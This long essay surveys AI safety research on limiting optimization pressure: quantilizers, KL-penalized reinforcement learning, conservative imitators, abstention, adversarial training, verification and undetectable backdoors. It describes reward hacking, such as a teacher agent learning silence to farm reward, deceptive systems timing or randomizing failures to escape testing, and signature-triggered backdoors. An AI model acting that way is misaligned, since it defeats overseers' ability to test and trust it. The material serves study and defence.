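Someone who wants better results but doesn't trust the scorer can choose among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced one such method, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which she published in 2016. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to perform each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

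Let γ(a) be the probability that the imitator proposes plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer drops every plan outside the top fraction and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

This is the condition for the bounded-selection guarantee, with k = log₂(1/q), applied to plans instead of inputs. So if each plan has a non-negative hidden cost that the score leaves out, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the imitator's. If the imitator's plans for saving money cost the company an average of £20 each in offended suppliers and legal trouble, a 0.1-quantilizer's plans cost at most £200 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most £2,000. The bound holds even if the company doesn't know which plans carry the costs. To build a rough 0.01-quantilizer, the company could sample 1,000 plans from the imitator, score them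 all, and choose one at random from the top ten.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. In a heap of a thousand, someone who picks at random from the best-looking hundred has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting the rotten one, but someone who always takes the best-looking apple might get the rotten one every time.

A 0.01-quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy that keeps the expected hidden cost within 100 times the imitator's for every possible pattern of costs. To stay within that limit, a strategy must never make any plan more than 100 times as likely as the imitator does. If it made one plan 150 times as likely, all the hidden cost might lie in that plan, and the expected cost would then be 150 times the imitator's. Keeping the best of 100 outputs obeys the same limit, but its average choice is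 at about the top 1 per cent mark, compared with the top 0.5 per cent mark for the quantilizer.

A critic objected that a quantilizer is in effect a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits. The critic considered the method a failure because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and found that approach unsatisfactory. But the limit on bits also makes the method relatively safe. With fewer than seven bits, the optimizer can choose among at most about a hundred options, and if these are typical of what a careful worker would do, they may include nothing very bad.

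### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's cost, so it guarantees little when that cost is high. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. An imitator is an obvious candidate, but its failures then add to the base cost, and the quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as likely.

Repetition weakens the bound in the same way as it does for best-of-n. Two decisions by a quantilizer with q = 1/8 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas a single quantilized choice between pairs could make it at most eight times as likely. This matters when actions are harmful only in combination. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute, starting from a base distribution in which both are equally likely, so it never makes either choice more than twice as likely as it was in that distribution.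 Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The trades could encode a dangerous AI even though no single trade was unusual.

Another difficulty arises if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Perhaps half of the worker's negotiating plans lose the company £1,000 by offending suppliers, and the other half gain it £1,000 in goodwill, so the hidden effects cancel out on average. But the harsh plans may all score higher on immediate savings, in which case a quantilizer with q = 1/2 would choose only those and lose £1,000 each time. The cost bound still holds, since the average cost, counting only losses, has only doubled from £500 to £1,000, but the company no longer gets the goodwill that offset those losses.

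Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden gains have an upper limit and hidden losses may have none. If both may be unlimited, no strategy that departs from the demonstrations at all has a guarantee. The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues that we should assume both may be unlimited for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have enormous effects far in the future. Only pure imitation is then safe in theory, and the post adds that it can give us a faster mind but not a better one.

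Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that missed part of what the designer wanted. A car was supposed to cross a hill to a finish line, but it earned reward for being as far right as possible. A one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the reward was the ordinary score, but the designer did not want the player to collect points by trapping the ball so that it kept bouncing between two bumpers.

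Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball machine trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on every task but did not clearly improve on imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the imitator on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Carey had expected quantilizing to do best at pinball, the only task for which it had a guarantee. These quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the top-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

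People who want a very capable system may find that quantilizing sacrifices too much performance. A developer can lower q to make the system more effective but riskier, as *Explained simply quantilizers* points out, or raise it to make the system safer but less effective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting the strength of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead a system optimizes as more promising. That would help with schemes that take many steps, but not with a single email that scores well for the wrong reason.

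### What a penalty budget can buy

Reinforcement learning, the usual next stage of training, changes the probabilities of the imitator's outputs rather than only selecting among outputs it has produced, so an output the imitator would almost never give can become routine. To prevent that, developers penalize the learner for departing from the imitator, usually by the KL divergence from the learner to the imitator. This measures how much evidence, on average, an observer would get from the learner's actions that they came from the learner rather than the imitator. We can treat the penalty as a limit on the total divergence, in nats, over a whole run.

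A budget like this looks like a number of bits of selection, but it is much more permissive. Suppose the imitator would do something with probability p, and the learner raises this to w without otherwise changing its behaviour. The cost is

w ln(w/p) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − p)).

Ten nats is about 14.4 bits. With 14.4 bits, bounded selection could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event, but not as high as one in 40,000, whereas a learner with a budget of ten nats can raise it to about 52 per cent. Making the event certain would take 20.7 nats, and because the budget limits only the average, the learner can use almost all of that on half of its runs and nearly nothing on the rest. Even an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could reach about 4 per cent.

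The penalty rules out anything to which the imitator gives a probability of exactly zero, because any chance of the learner doing it would make the penalty infinite. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse. With a limit of 1 per cent, the learner could take the highest-scoring action about 1 per cent of the time, even if the imitator was perfect and the demonstrator would never take that action. The safety of the penalty therefore depends on how little probability the imitator gives to things the demonstrator would never do.

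### Why an ideal imitator leaves the door open

In a paper at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, Cohen and colleagues proved that a very careful imitator leaves too much probability on actions the demonstrator would never take. They considered an ideal Bayesian predictor that starts with every computer program that could model the demonstrator. It gives a program of length L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the data well.

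If the recording ends before 2030, we can take any program that predicts the office worker accurately and write a second program that runs the first until 2030 and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer because it also has to specify the date, the reward and a search for the best plan. If these additions take D bits, its initial weight is 2^(−D) times that of the first.

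The two programs make identical predictions for every day before 2030, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however long the recording is. The same construction works for every program that predicts the worker. When 2030 arrives, at least about 2^(−D) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the prediction that she will now start maximizing reward. The real worker would never do this, but nothing in the data rules it out.

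Suppose a reinforcement learner has to stay close to this imitator. It can behave exactly like the imitator until 2030, which adds no divergence, and then switch to maximizing reward. All of its later behaviour adds at most D bits of divergence. After the learner takes a few reward-maximizing actions, the imitator's input includes them, and they are strong evidence for the programs that predicted them. The imitator then assigns high probability to more such actions, so the learner can continue with little further divergence.

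If D were 200 bits, which is probably far too low for a real program, the switch would add a penalty of about 139 nats. Spread over a year of 2.5 million actions, this is less than 0.0001 nats per action. A developer who looked only at the average penalty per action would see almost no sign of the switch.

The argument depends on the behaviour being simple to describe. A long, arbitrary sequence of inhuman actions would need a long program and incur a much larger penalty. But a policy of maximizing reward can be described briefly, as "try every plan and take the one with the highest score", however hard it is to carry out. The triggering event also has to be simple and unprecedented, such as a new date or the billionth action.

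More data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

None of this shows up as a failure on natural inputs. The imitator would score almost perfectly on the recording, and sampling from it directly in 2030 would almost certainly produce what the worker would do. A true worst-case guarantee would help because it would also cover inputs that contain earlier inhuman actions. If the imitator gave inhuman actions a total probability of at most 10⁻⁹ after every possible history, each one would add to the learner's KL penalty. A limit of 20 nats would then allow about three such actions in a year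 if the learner spread the risk over all 2.5 million actions. The ideal Bayesian imitator offers no such protection, because after the learner is penalized for one inhuman action, it can take more with no further penalty.

The theorem applies to a predictor that nobody can build, because it would have to consider every possible program. The theorem shows only that a policy with a very high reward fits within the budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward, and the researchers have in mind a system that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. They accept that present systems are too weak to show this failure in full.

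### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To see whether any of this carries over to real models, the researchers trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text, played the student. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent could not stray too far from it. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the agent had a budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

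The agents learned to be silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so an agent could reliably accumulate reward through a long exchange of empty messages. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty messages into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent had too little to change the spacing and could not always keep the student silent, though it used almost all its budget trying.

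With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the relevant conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was much further from the human data than from the model of that data. They could not check this directly, and web text does contain many broken transcripts. Even without such transcripts, staying silent would use little of the budget after several empty messages, because another empty message is then a reasonable prediction.

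They also doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, which halved the budget per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agent behave more like the imitator. This happened because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified imitator over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time. It also judged the agents' behaviour simpler and more predictable.

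The experiment supports the claim that a learner can move an imitator into a simple pattern with a one-time divergence from it, then stay in that pattern with little further divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward. The sample was also small. The researchers trained seven agents, three with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward.

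### Whether rewards generalize further than behaviour

In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter doubted that the problem was unique to imitation. The commenter argued that if a situation is familiar enough for us to extrapolate from past rewards to future ones, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it as well, and that in a truly strange situation the reward would be unreliable too.

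The reply was that rewards generalize further than behaviour. We can sensibly give a high reward for winning at chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if we would not have taken some of the steps ourselves. There are limits to how much extrapolation we want, but an AI could still achieve many ordinary goals by unusual means. Another commenter said more bluntly that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do.

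The objection also sets too low a standard for the imitator. In the theorem, the imitator may extrapolate very well and put nearly all its probability on what the worker would really do in 2030. The learner needs only the small remaining probability. To stop the learner, the imitator would have to be confident enough to make that remainder far too small to use within the budget, which takes much more than a good guess about normal behaviour.

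Another commenter compared the result to adversarial images. In both cases, a search maximizes a flawed function while staying within a fixed distance of something normal, measured in pixels for the images and in nats for the agent. The commenter suggested checking text at several scales, since a conversation in which each token is plausible may look very odd in summary. This would probably have caught the silent teacher, but it might miss a policy that looks normal in summary and is harmful in a few details. Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the imitator so that it asks for help when it is uncertain.

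### How much pressure the average can bear

The table assumes that, on average, one in a billion of the imitator's outputs (or of its runs, for reinforcement learning) falls outside the human range.

| Method | Pressure | Highest possible failure rate | Guarantee needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompts of a kind found once in 10,000 inputs | 13.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 | Bounded-selection |
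| Prompts from an automated search | Depends on the search | No useful limit | Limited-search |
| Best of 10,000 outputs | 13.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 | Bounded-selection, for outputs |
| One choice by a 0.01-quantilizer | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10 million | Bounded-selection, for outputs |
| Reinforcement learning within 10 nats | No fixed limit in bits | 52 per cent | Worst-case, including inputs that follow inhuman actions |

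In practice, the average stops being informative well before thirty bits, because no ordinary test can establish a rate as low as one in a billion. If a company checks a million natural outputs and finds no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That bound becomes uninformative at around 18 bits. If the company accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of an inhuman output, it can keep the best of at most about 330 outputs.

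Testing the whole arrangement under weak optimization can't safely extend this limit. *Embedded Agency* warns that the adversaries a system's own optimization creates don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough. The company could keep the best of ten drafts for years without trouble and still learn very little about what it would get by keeping the best of a million.

A guarantee that holds only on average allows very little reinforcement learning. Even if only one in a billion of the imitator's runs contained anything inhuman, the company would have to set the budget at about 0.013 nats for the whole run to be sure of keeping that risk below one in a thousand after training. The smaller of the two budgets in the teacher experiment was nearly 800 times as large.

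## Ways to secure behaviour on inputs the training data did not cover

A company that lets strangers write to its office-worker imitator, or trains it further with rewards, may need a guarantee about the imitator's behaviour on inputs that are not in the recording. If no method can provide one, requiring it would in effect ban the design. Researchers have tried letting a system ask a human or refuse to answer, training it on failures found by a search, and proving that no failures remain. None of these methods yet gives a usable worst-case guarantee for a system as complicated as this imitator, but they fall short for different reasons.

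### Asking when the models disagree

The ideal Bayesian imitator left a gap for a reinforcement learner because it averaged over every plausible model of the worker, including one that expected her to start maximizing reward in 2030. The conservative imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead gives each action a the lowest probability that any leading model gives it:

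q(a) = min of π(a) over the leading models π.

If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability,

θ = 1 − Σ q(a),

the imitator asks the worker to choose the action herself.

Suppose a new supplier asks for a payment, and the imitator has two leading models of what she would do.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
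| Ring the supplier to check | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask her boss | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Pay at once | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The conservative imitator acts alone 60 per cent of the time and asks her the other 40 per cent. It never pays at once by itself. If B is right, immediate payments still happen 16 per cent of the time, but only when the imitator asks her and she chooses to pay. An imitator that averaged the models, with 90 per cent of its belief on A and 10 per cent on B, would pay at once 4 per cent of the time, even if A is right and she would never do so.

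Her answers also settle the disagreement. If she asks her boss the first three times the imitator consults her, the weight on B falls from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A model counts as leading only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. With α at 1 per cent, the imitator would then drop B and handle these requests without consulting her.

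The imitator likewise ignores the model that predicts a change in 2030 if that model's weight is below the cut-off. Otherwise, the model's predictions will differ from the others' when 2030 arrives, so the imitator will ask the worker, whose ordinary answers will soon rule out the mistaken model. As long as an accurate model is among those with the most weight, the imitator does not give inhuman behaviour even a small probability that a reinforcement learner required to stay close to it could exploit.

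*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the work, applies this to hidden subagents that pursue their own goals. A model corrupted by such a subagent can cause harm only by predicting something the accurate model doesn't, and the imitator asks for help when the models disagree. The post adds that such subagents may not be easy to remove in practice.

### How far the guarantee goes

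The safety of this imitator depends on a simple inequality. While the accurate model is among the leaders, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the worker does. When it asks, which happens with probability θ, she chooses with her own probabilities. The total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times hers. Over a run of T steps these factors multiply, so the run is at most

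(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_T)

times as likely as it would be with her acting throughout.

If the query probabilities in a run add up to at most 5, this product is at most e⁵, or about 148. The company could enforce that limit by handing the job back to the worker once the total reached 5. An event she would cause with probability 10⁻⁹ would then have a probability of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. In effect, replacing her with the imitator would apply at most 7.2 bits of selection to the course of events.

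The inequality holds wherever the inputs come from, so it also covers inputs unlike anything in the recording. When the pipe bursts, models that make the same predictions about invoices may make different ones about electricians, in which case the imitator asks. When the thief's corrupted file arrives, the imitator pays without asking only if every leading model, including the accurate one, assigns some probability to her paying. According to Cohen and colleagues, earlier theory assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. They give the example of a sales representative, who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

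They also had to show that the questions become rare and that the accurate model stays among the leaders. They prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight the imitator first gave to the accurate model. This allows unlimited questions provided they become less frequent. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t has a finite sum of cubes, but would ask about 2,000 times in its first million actions. The chance that the accurate model ever drops out of the leading set is at most α/w.

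A lower α makes the imitator safer but lets it ask more often. If w is 10 per cent and α is 1/1,000, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the accurate model always stays among the leaders. Lowering α to 1/10,000 raises this to 99.9 per cent but multiplies s by a thousand. With ten possible actions, s is about 2.5 trillion even when α is 1/1,000, so an imitator taking ten thousand actions a day could ask about every one for 690,000 years without exceeding the bound.

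The main theorem combines these results. Let p be the probability of some bad event over T steps if the worker acts throughout, and let X = T²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens with the imitator acting, and the accurate model always among the leaders, is at most

T²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³.

For a single step, this is the very weak bound described earlier. Over a day of 10,000 actions, with the same figures, the bound drops below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power of minus 2.7 million. For a real company, the inequality with a limit on questions would be much more useful than the theorem's final bound.

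The imitator may make far fewer queries than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. The imitator had to learn 12 numbers, each with three possible values, so it started with 531,441 models. A client would quit after strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If every model began with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this simulation would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

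### What the theorem assumes

In the simulation, the true travel agent was one of the models, as the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues accept that including an exact model of a real person will often be infeasible, and hope a close approximation would be enough. Designers also have to set α well below w, which they can only estimate because they don't know which model is accurate.

The results about events also need a human to always be available to answer the imitator's questions, and they need the environment and the worker to respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. A fraudster who can see when the imitator refers a question to a human, and changes his story when it does, breaks the second condition, but a message that the thief prepared in advance on a copy of the imitator does not.

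Ideally, the models would include every program that runs within a suitable time limit, but running them all would take too much computation. Even in the travel agent's simplified world, having 100 unknown numbers instead of 12 would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

Practical versions use a few neural networks. Cohen and colleagues describe 2019 work by Kunal Menda and others, in which an imitator defers to the demonstrator when a group of trained imitators disagree enough. Menda and colleagues found that this made the imitator more robust. However, separately trained networks often share mistakes. If every network in the group would pay when it receives the thief's message, the lowest probability any of them gives to paying is still high, and the imitator pays without asking. The method protects against a chosen input only if at least one leading model is right about it.

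### Attacks on the person who answers

An attacker who can't make the imitator do something inhuman can still overload the worker who answers its questions, by sending strange messages that make the models disagree. If he sends a thousand a day and each takes her two minutes, she has about 33 hours of work every day. The limit on questions still applies, because her answers gradually remove the disagreement, but a limit in the trillions would not help her, so the company would do better to block him.

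The thief may gain more by deceiving her. The theorem allows the payment if a forged letter would have fooled her anyway, and her answer also becomes training data. Model A gave no probability to paying immediately, so if the forged letter leads her to do that even once, the imitator rules A out. With only B left, it will pay 40 per cent of similar requests without asking her. This may accurately imitate someone who can be fooled, but the thief can now get repeated payments after deceiving her once.

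Answering questions may also change how she behaves, because she now sees a series of odd cases without the context of a whole day's work. If she chooses differently as a result, her answers no longer show what she would have done in the job.

The company could instead let her watch the imitator and intervene. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a mentor may not recognize that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if we would trust the mentor never to take those actions by accident. The conservative imitator reduces this risk by having her choose an action rather than approve one.

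Cohen and Hutter's own proposal applies similar caution to an agent that seeks reward. The agent considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. When a mentor might do much better, the agent may defer to them.

Their theorem covers any event, within a chosen limit on complexity, that has never happened before. Designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that the probability of it never being the first to cause the event is as close to 1 as they like. They don't need to know how to specify the event in advance. The agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, so it could suit a company that wants bigger discounts than its worker gets. But in general nobody can carry out the calculations the agent requires.

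### Refusing to answer

When there is nobody to ask, a system can refuse to respond to inputs it might get wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that refusing allows a guarantee against an adversary who sees everything, for yes-or-no questions such as "Would the worker pay this invoice?" Each question must have one right answer, determined by a rule from a known class. The flexibility of that class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign every possible combination of answers.

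The learner first trains a classifier on n questions with known answers. An adversary who can see the classifier, the training data and the correct rule then takes n ordinary questions and replaces as many as he likes with his own. The learner sees the whole batch, without the right answers, and decides which questions to refuse. With probability at least 1 − δ, it answers at most a share ε of the batch wrongly, and would refuse at most a share ε of the original ordinary questions, where

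ε = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With a VC dimension of 10 and a million questions, ε is about 2 per cent.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on all the training questions but disagrees with it on many questions in the batch. It refuses every question on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of the remaining questions. The correct rule is among those it searches, so if the classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of those questions, the correct rule would disagree with it that often and the algorithm would not have stopped.

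For example, suppose the worker pays any invoice within a fixed range of amounts. The recording shows that she paid invoices from £200 to £4,800 and refused those below £100 or above £9,000. The learner can safely predict that she would pay £3,000 and refuse £12,000, but it can't tell whether she would pay £6,000. It can avoid errors by giving no answer for amounts between £100 and £200 or between £4,800 and £9,000. But a supplier whose invoices are all for about £6,000 would never get an answer.

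Therefore, no useful limit on refusals can hold for every set of inputs. If 5 per cent of the mail comes from new accounting software, refusals may rise by up to five percentage points. If the learner refuses 2 per cent of natural inputs, k bits of selection can raise the refusal rate to at most 2ᵏ × 2 per cent. With six bits, that maximum exceeds 100 per cent, so the learner may refuse every input, but the limit on wrong answers still holds.

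That limit has a serious weakness for high-stakes decisions because it applies to a share of the batch. At 2 per cent, it allows 20,000 wrong answers in a million. A larger batch lowers the share, but the number of errors allowed still grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The theorem therefore protects a company against a high share of bad messages, but it can't guarantee that every payment will be right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes of rules, no learner can achieve an error below order √(d/n).

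The learner needs to see the whole batch because an adversary who finds one mistake can send the same input repeatedly, and the repetition is suspicious even though each copy looks normal on its own. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) repeats that unlabelled test inputs are provably necessary for such guarantees. The bank could supply them by holding payments for a day and letting the learner examine them together before releasing any. An imitator that has to answer an email immediately can use the method only to flag mistakes afterwards.

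The researchers tested a version of the method on handwritten letters. In one test, the adversary found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. In another, the researchers trained on lower-case letters and then mixed in capitals. The system was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it refused were adversarial examples or capitals.

The office worker fits the theory less well because she may give different answers to the same question on different days. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of questions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below √η. If η is 1 per cent, that limit is about 10 per cent. Refusing isn't always safe, because the water keeps running if the imitator declines to choose an electrician.

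### Training on failures that a search has found

Developers can also use adversarial training before deployment. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used it to try to stop a system from ever failing in one particular way (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model was given three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and wrote the next one. An injury to a character stood in for a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence it judged to describe an injury, and the system failed if an injury got through.

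Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and another language model paraphrased them. The researchers then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. In all, the researchers added about 19,000 examples from these attacks to the training data.

Adversarial training made new failures harder to find. Contractors took 26 minutes on average instead of 13 with the tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. But on ordinary stories, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, so the training made no measurable difference to the average-case failure rate. It improved the limited-search guarantee, but a thief could easily spend 26 minutes looking for a failure.

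Even the 26-minute figure depended on who was searching. The contractors' later examples were often borderline, such as one in which a character turned out to be in the afterlife. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with other strategies, they found examples with more direct injuries.

Much of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2 per cent, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless examples. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones, since the generator could always write another sentence. Ziegler accepted in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that such caution would probably be a bigger drawback in tasks with fewer good options. The office worker has many polite ways to answer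 a supplier, but usually only one correct amount to pay.

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He had hoped for a much lower failure rate, and he thought the classifier was probably still vulnerable to attacks unlike those in its training. He also related the two measurements to ways a deceptive system might avoid detection. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, and a search for unusual inputs might reveal this. Or it could fail at random, rarely enough that testers would probably never see it but often enough that it would probably fail at least once over a long deployment.

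By 2026, developers had automated the attacker, with similar results. OpenAI's automated attacker still sometimes fooled GPT-6 Astra, which had trained against it. In the spam-detection study, training against a weak attack was not enough to stop a strong one. Adversarial training can make known kinds of attack much less successful, but it gives much less assurance about other kinds.

### Searching over descriptions of inputs

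In 2018, Christiano illustrated the basic difficulty with an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A developer who searches for a year finds 23 failures, and one with a thousand times as much computing power finds 33. The world is much more complex than any training process, so it will eventually produce failures that the developer could not find.

The search may be easier if the adversary only has to describe an input. Suppose an imitator misbehaves when a message contains the solution to a hard logic puzzle. An adversary who can't solve the puzzle can still write "a message that contains the solution". If developers could tell how the imitator would behave on a message that fits this description, they could train away the misbehaviour without finding the solution. Christiano called such descriptions pseudo-inputs, and Hubinger develops the idea in *Relaxed adversarial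 training for inner alignment*.

Christiano set two conditions. The adversary must be able to easily find a description on which the system behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and the system must be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description reasonably easily. The permitted descriptions could therefore include "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because no agent could be safe on inputs defined by its own failure.

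Hubinger approximates the risk in deployment as

max over descriptions D of P(D) × P(unacceptable behaviour | D),

where P(D) is the probability of an input that fits D. If a solution to the puzzle turns up by chance once in a trillion messages and always triggers the trap, the risk per message is 10⁻¹². But if an attacker already has the solution, he can send it deliberately and make P(D) close to 1. To protect against him, developers have to make the second factor small for every description, including very improbable ones.

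They then have to estimate that factor without an example, which probably means examining the system's internals. Christiano argued that this might be possible because training makes a model intelligent only through what it does on the training data, so an intelligent failure must use parts of the model that are active on that data. For instance, an imitator with the puzzle trap would have to check ordinary messages for a solution, and a researcher might notice this check even without knowing the solution.

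This argument applies better to a hidden plan than to the thief's corrupted file. The file needs no intelligent response, and may accidentally activate the imitator's ordinary routine for paying invoices. Repeatedly training away whatever failures researchers can see inside a model is also dangerous, because it may leave only failures they can't understand. Christiano thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

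Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that adversarial training has to find every way a system could fail, because one missed failure is enough for a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough information about the system might find them all, but he did not see how developers could know that it had.

That is a strong objection to claiming a worst-case guarantee, since developers would have to deploy the imitator without knowing whether they had one. The objection matters less for a limited-search guarantee. If developers search using the imitator's parameters and far more computing power than any likely attacker has, and they look for the kinds of attack an attacker might use, then finding nothing is good evidence that an attacker will fail too.

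### Proof, and backdoors that nobody can detect

Verification aims to replace the search with a proof that covers every input. Suppose a small part of a network calculates 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0 and 0.2. The result must then be between 0.6 and 1.2, so it is positive for every permitted input, and there is no need to test each one. The same reasoning can continue through the network, but the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything useful as the network gets larger.

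The proof also needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. Shah considered this a likely deal-breaker, because nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, or for everything a careful office worker would do. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the human as the specification and proving that the fast system agrees with it, though someone would still have to show that the slow model was right.

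Shah also expected verification to need vastly more checks than training. Christiano thought the extra checking might be modest if the property was easy to satisfy compared with the task itself. "Never pay more than £500 without approval" is such a property. The bank can enforce it in ordinary software outside the imitator, and engineers can verify that software without understanding the imitator. This limits the size of any single unapproved payment even in the worst case, but it doesn't guarantee that the worker would have made the payment.

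Cryptography can limit what anyone learns by examining a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, shows how a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model using a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the response the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

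If the vendor's trainer did this to the office-worker imitator, testers could send it messages for years without finding a failure. Suppose a random string is a valid signature with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. The imitator would be an extreme version of Imitator B, with a trigger that only someone with the key could find. It would have an excellent average-case guarantee and withstand any practical search by anyone else, but a person with the key could make it pay whenever they liked.

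A tester who can read the model may notice the signature check. But for some learning algorithms that use random features, the researchers show how to hide a backdoor even from someone who has the model's full description and training data. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the algorithm's random numbers. The researchers conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible.

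This rules out a general method for reliably determining, in a practical amount of time, that any finished model from an untrusted supplier has no dangerous inputs. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular models, especially those designed to be easy to verify. It also doesn't show that honest training produces undetectable failures, since somebody has to plant these backdoors deliberately. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors from those that an attacker creates by tampering with training data. Goldwasser and other colleagues have also studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them.

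A company that buys an imitator therefore needs some reason to trust how the vendor trained it, including where the random numbers used in training came from. If the company trains the imitator itself, it can rule out a planted backdoor by controlling that process, but the imitator may still have failures from ordinary training.
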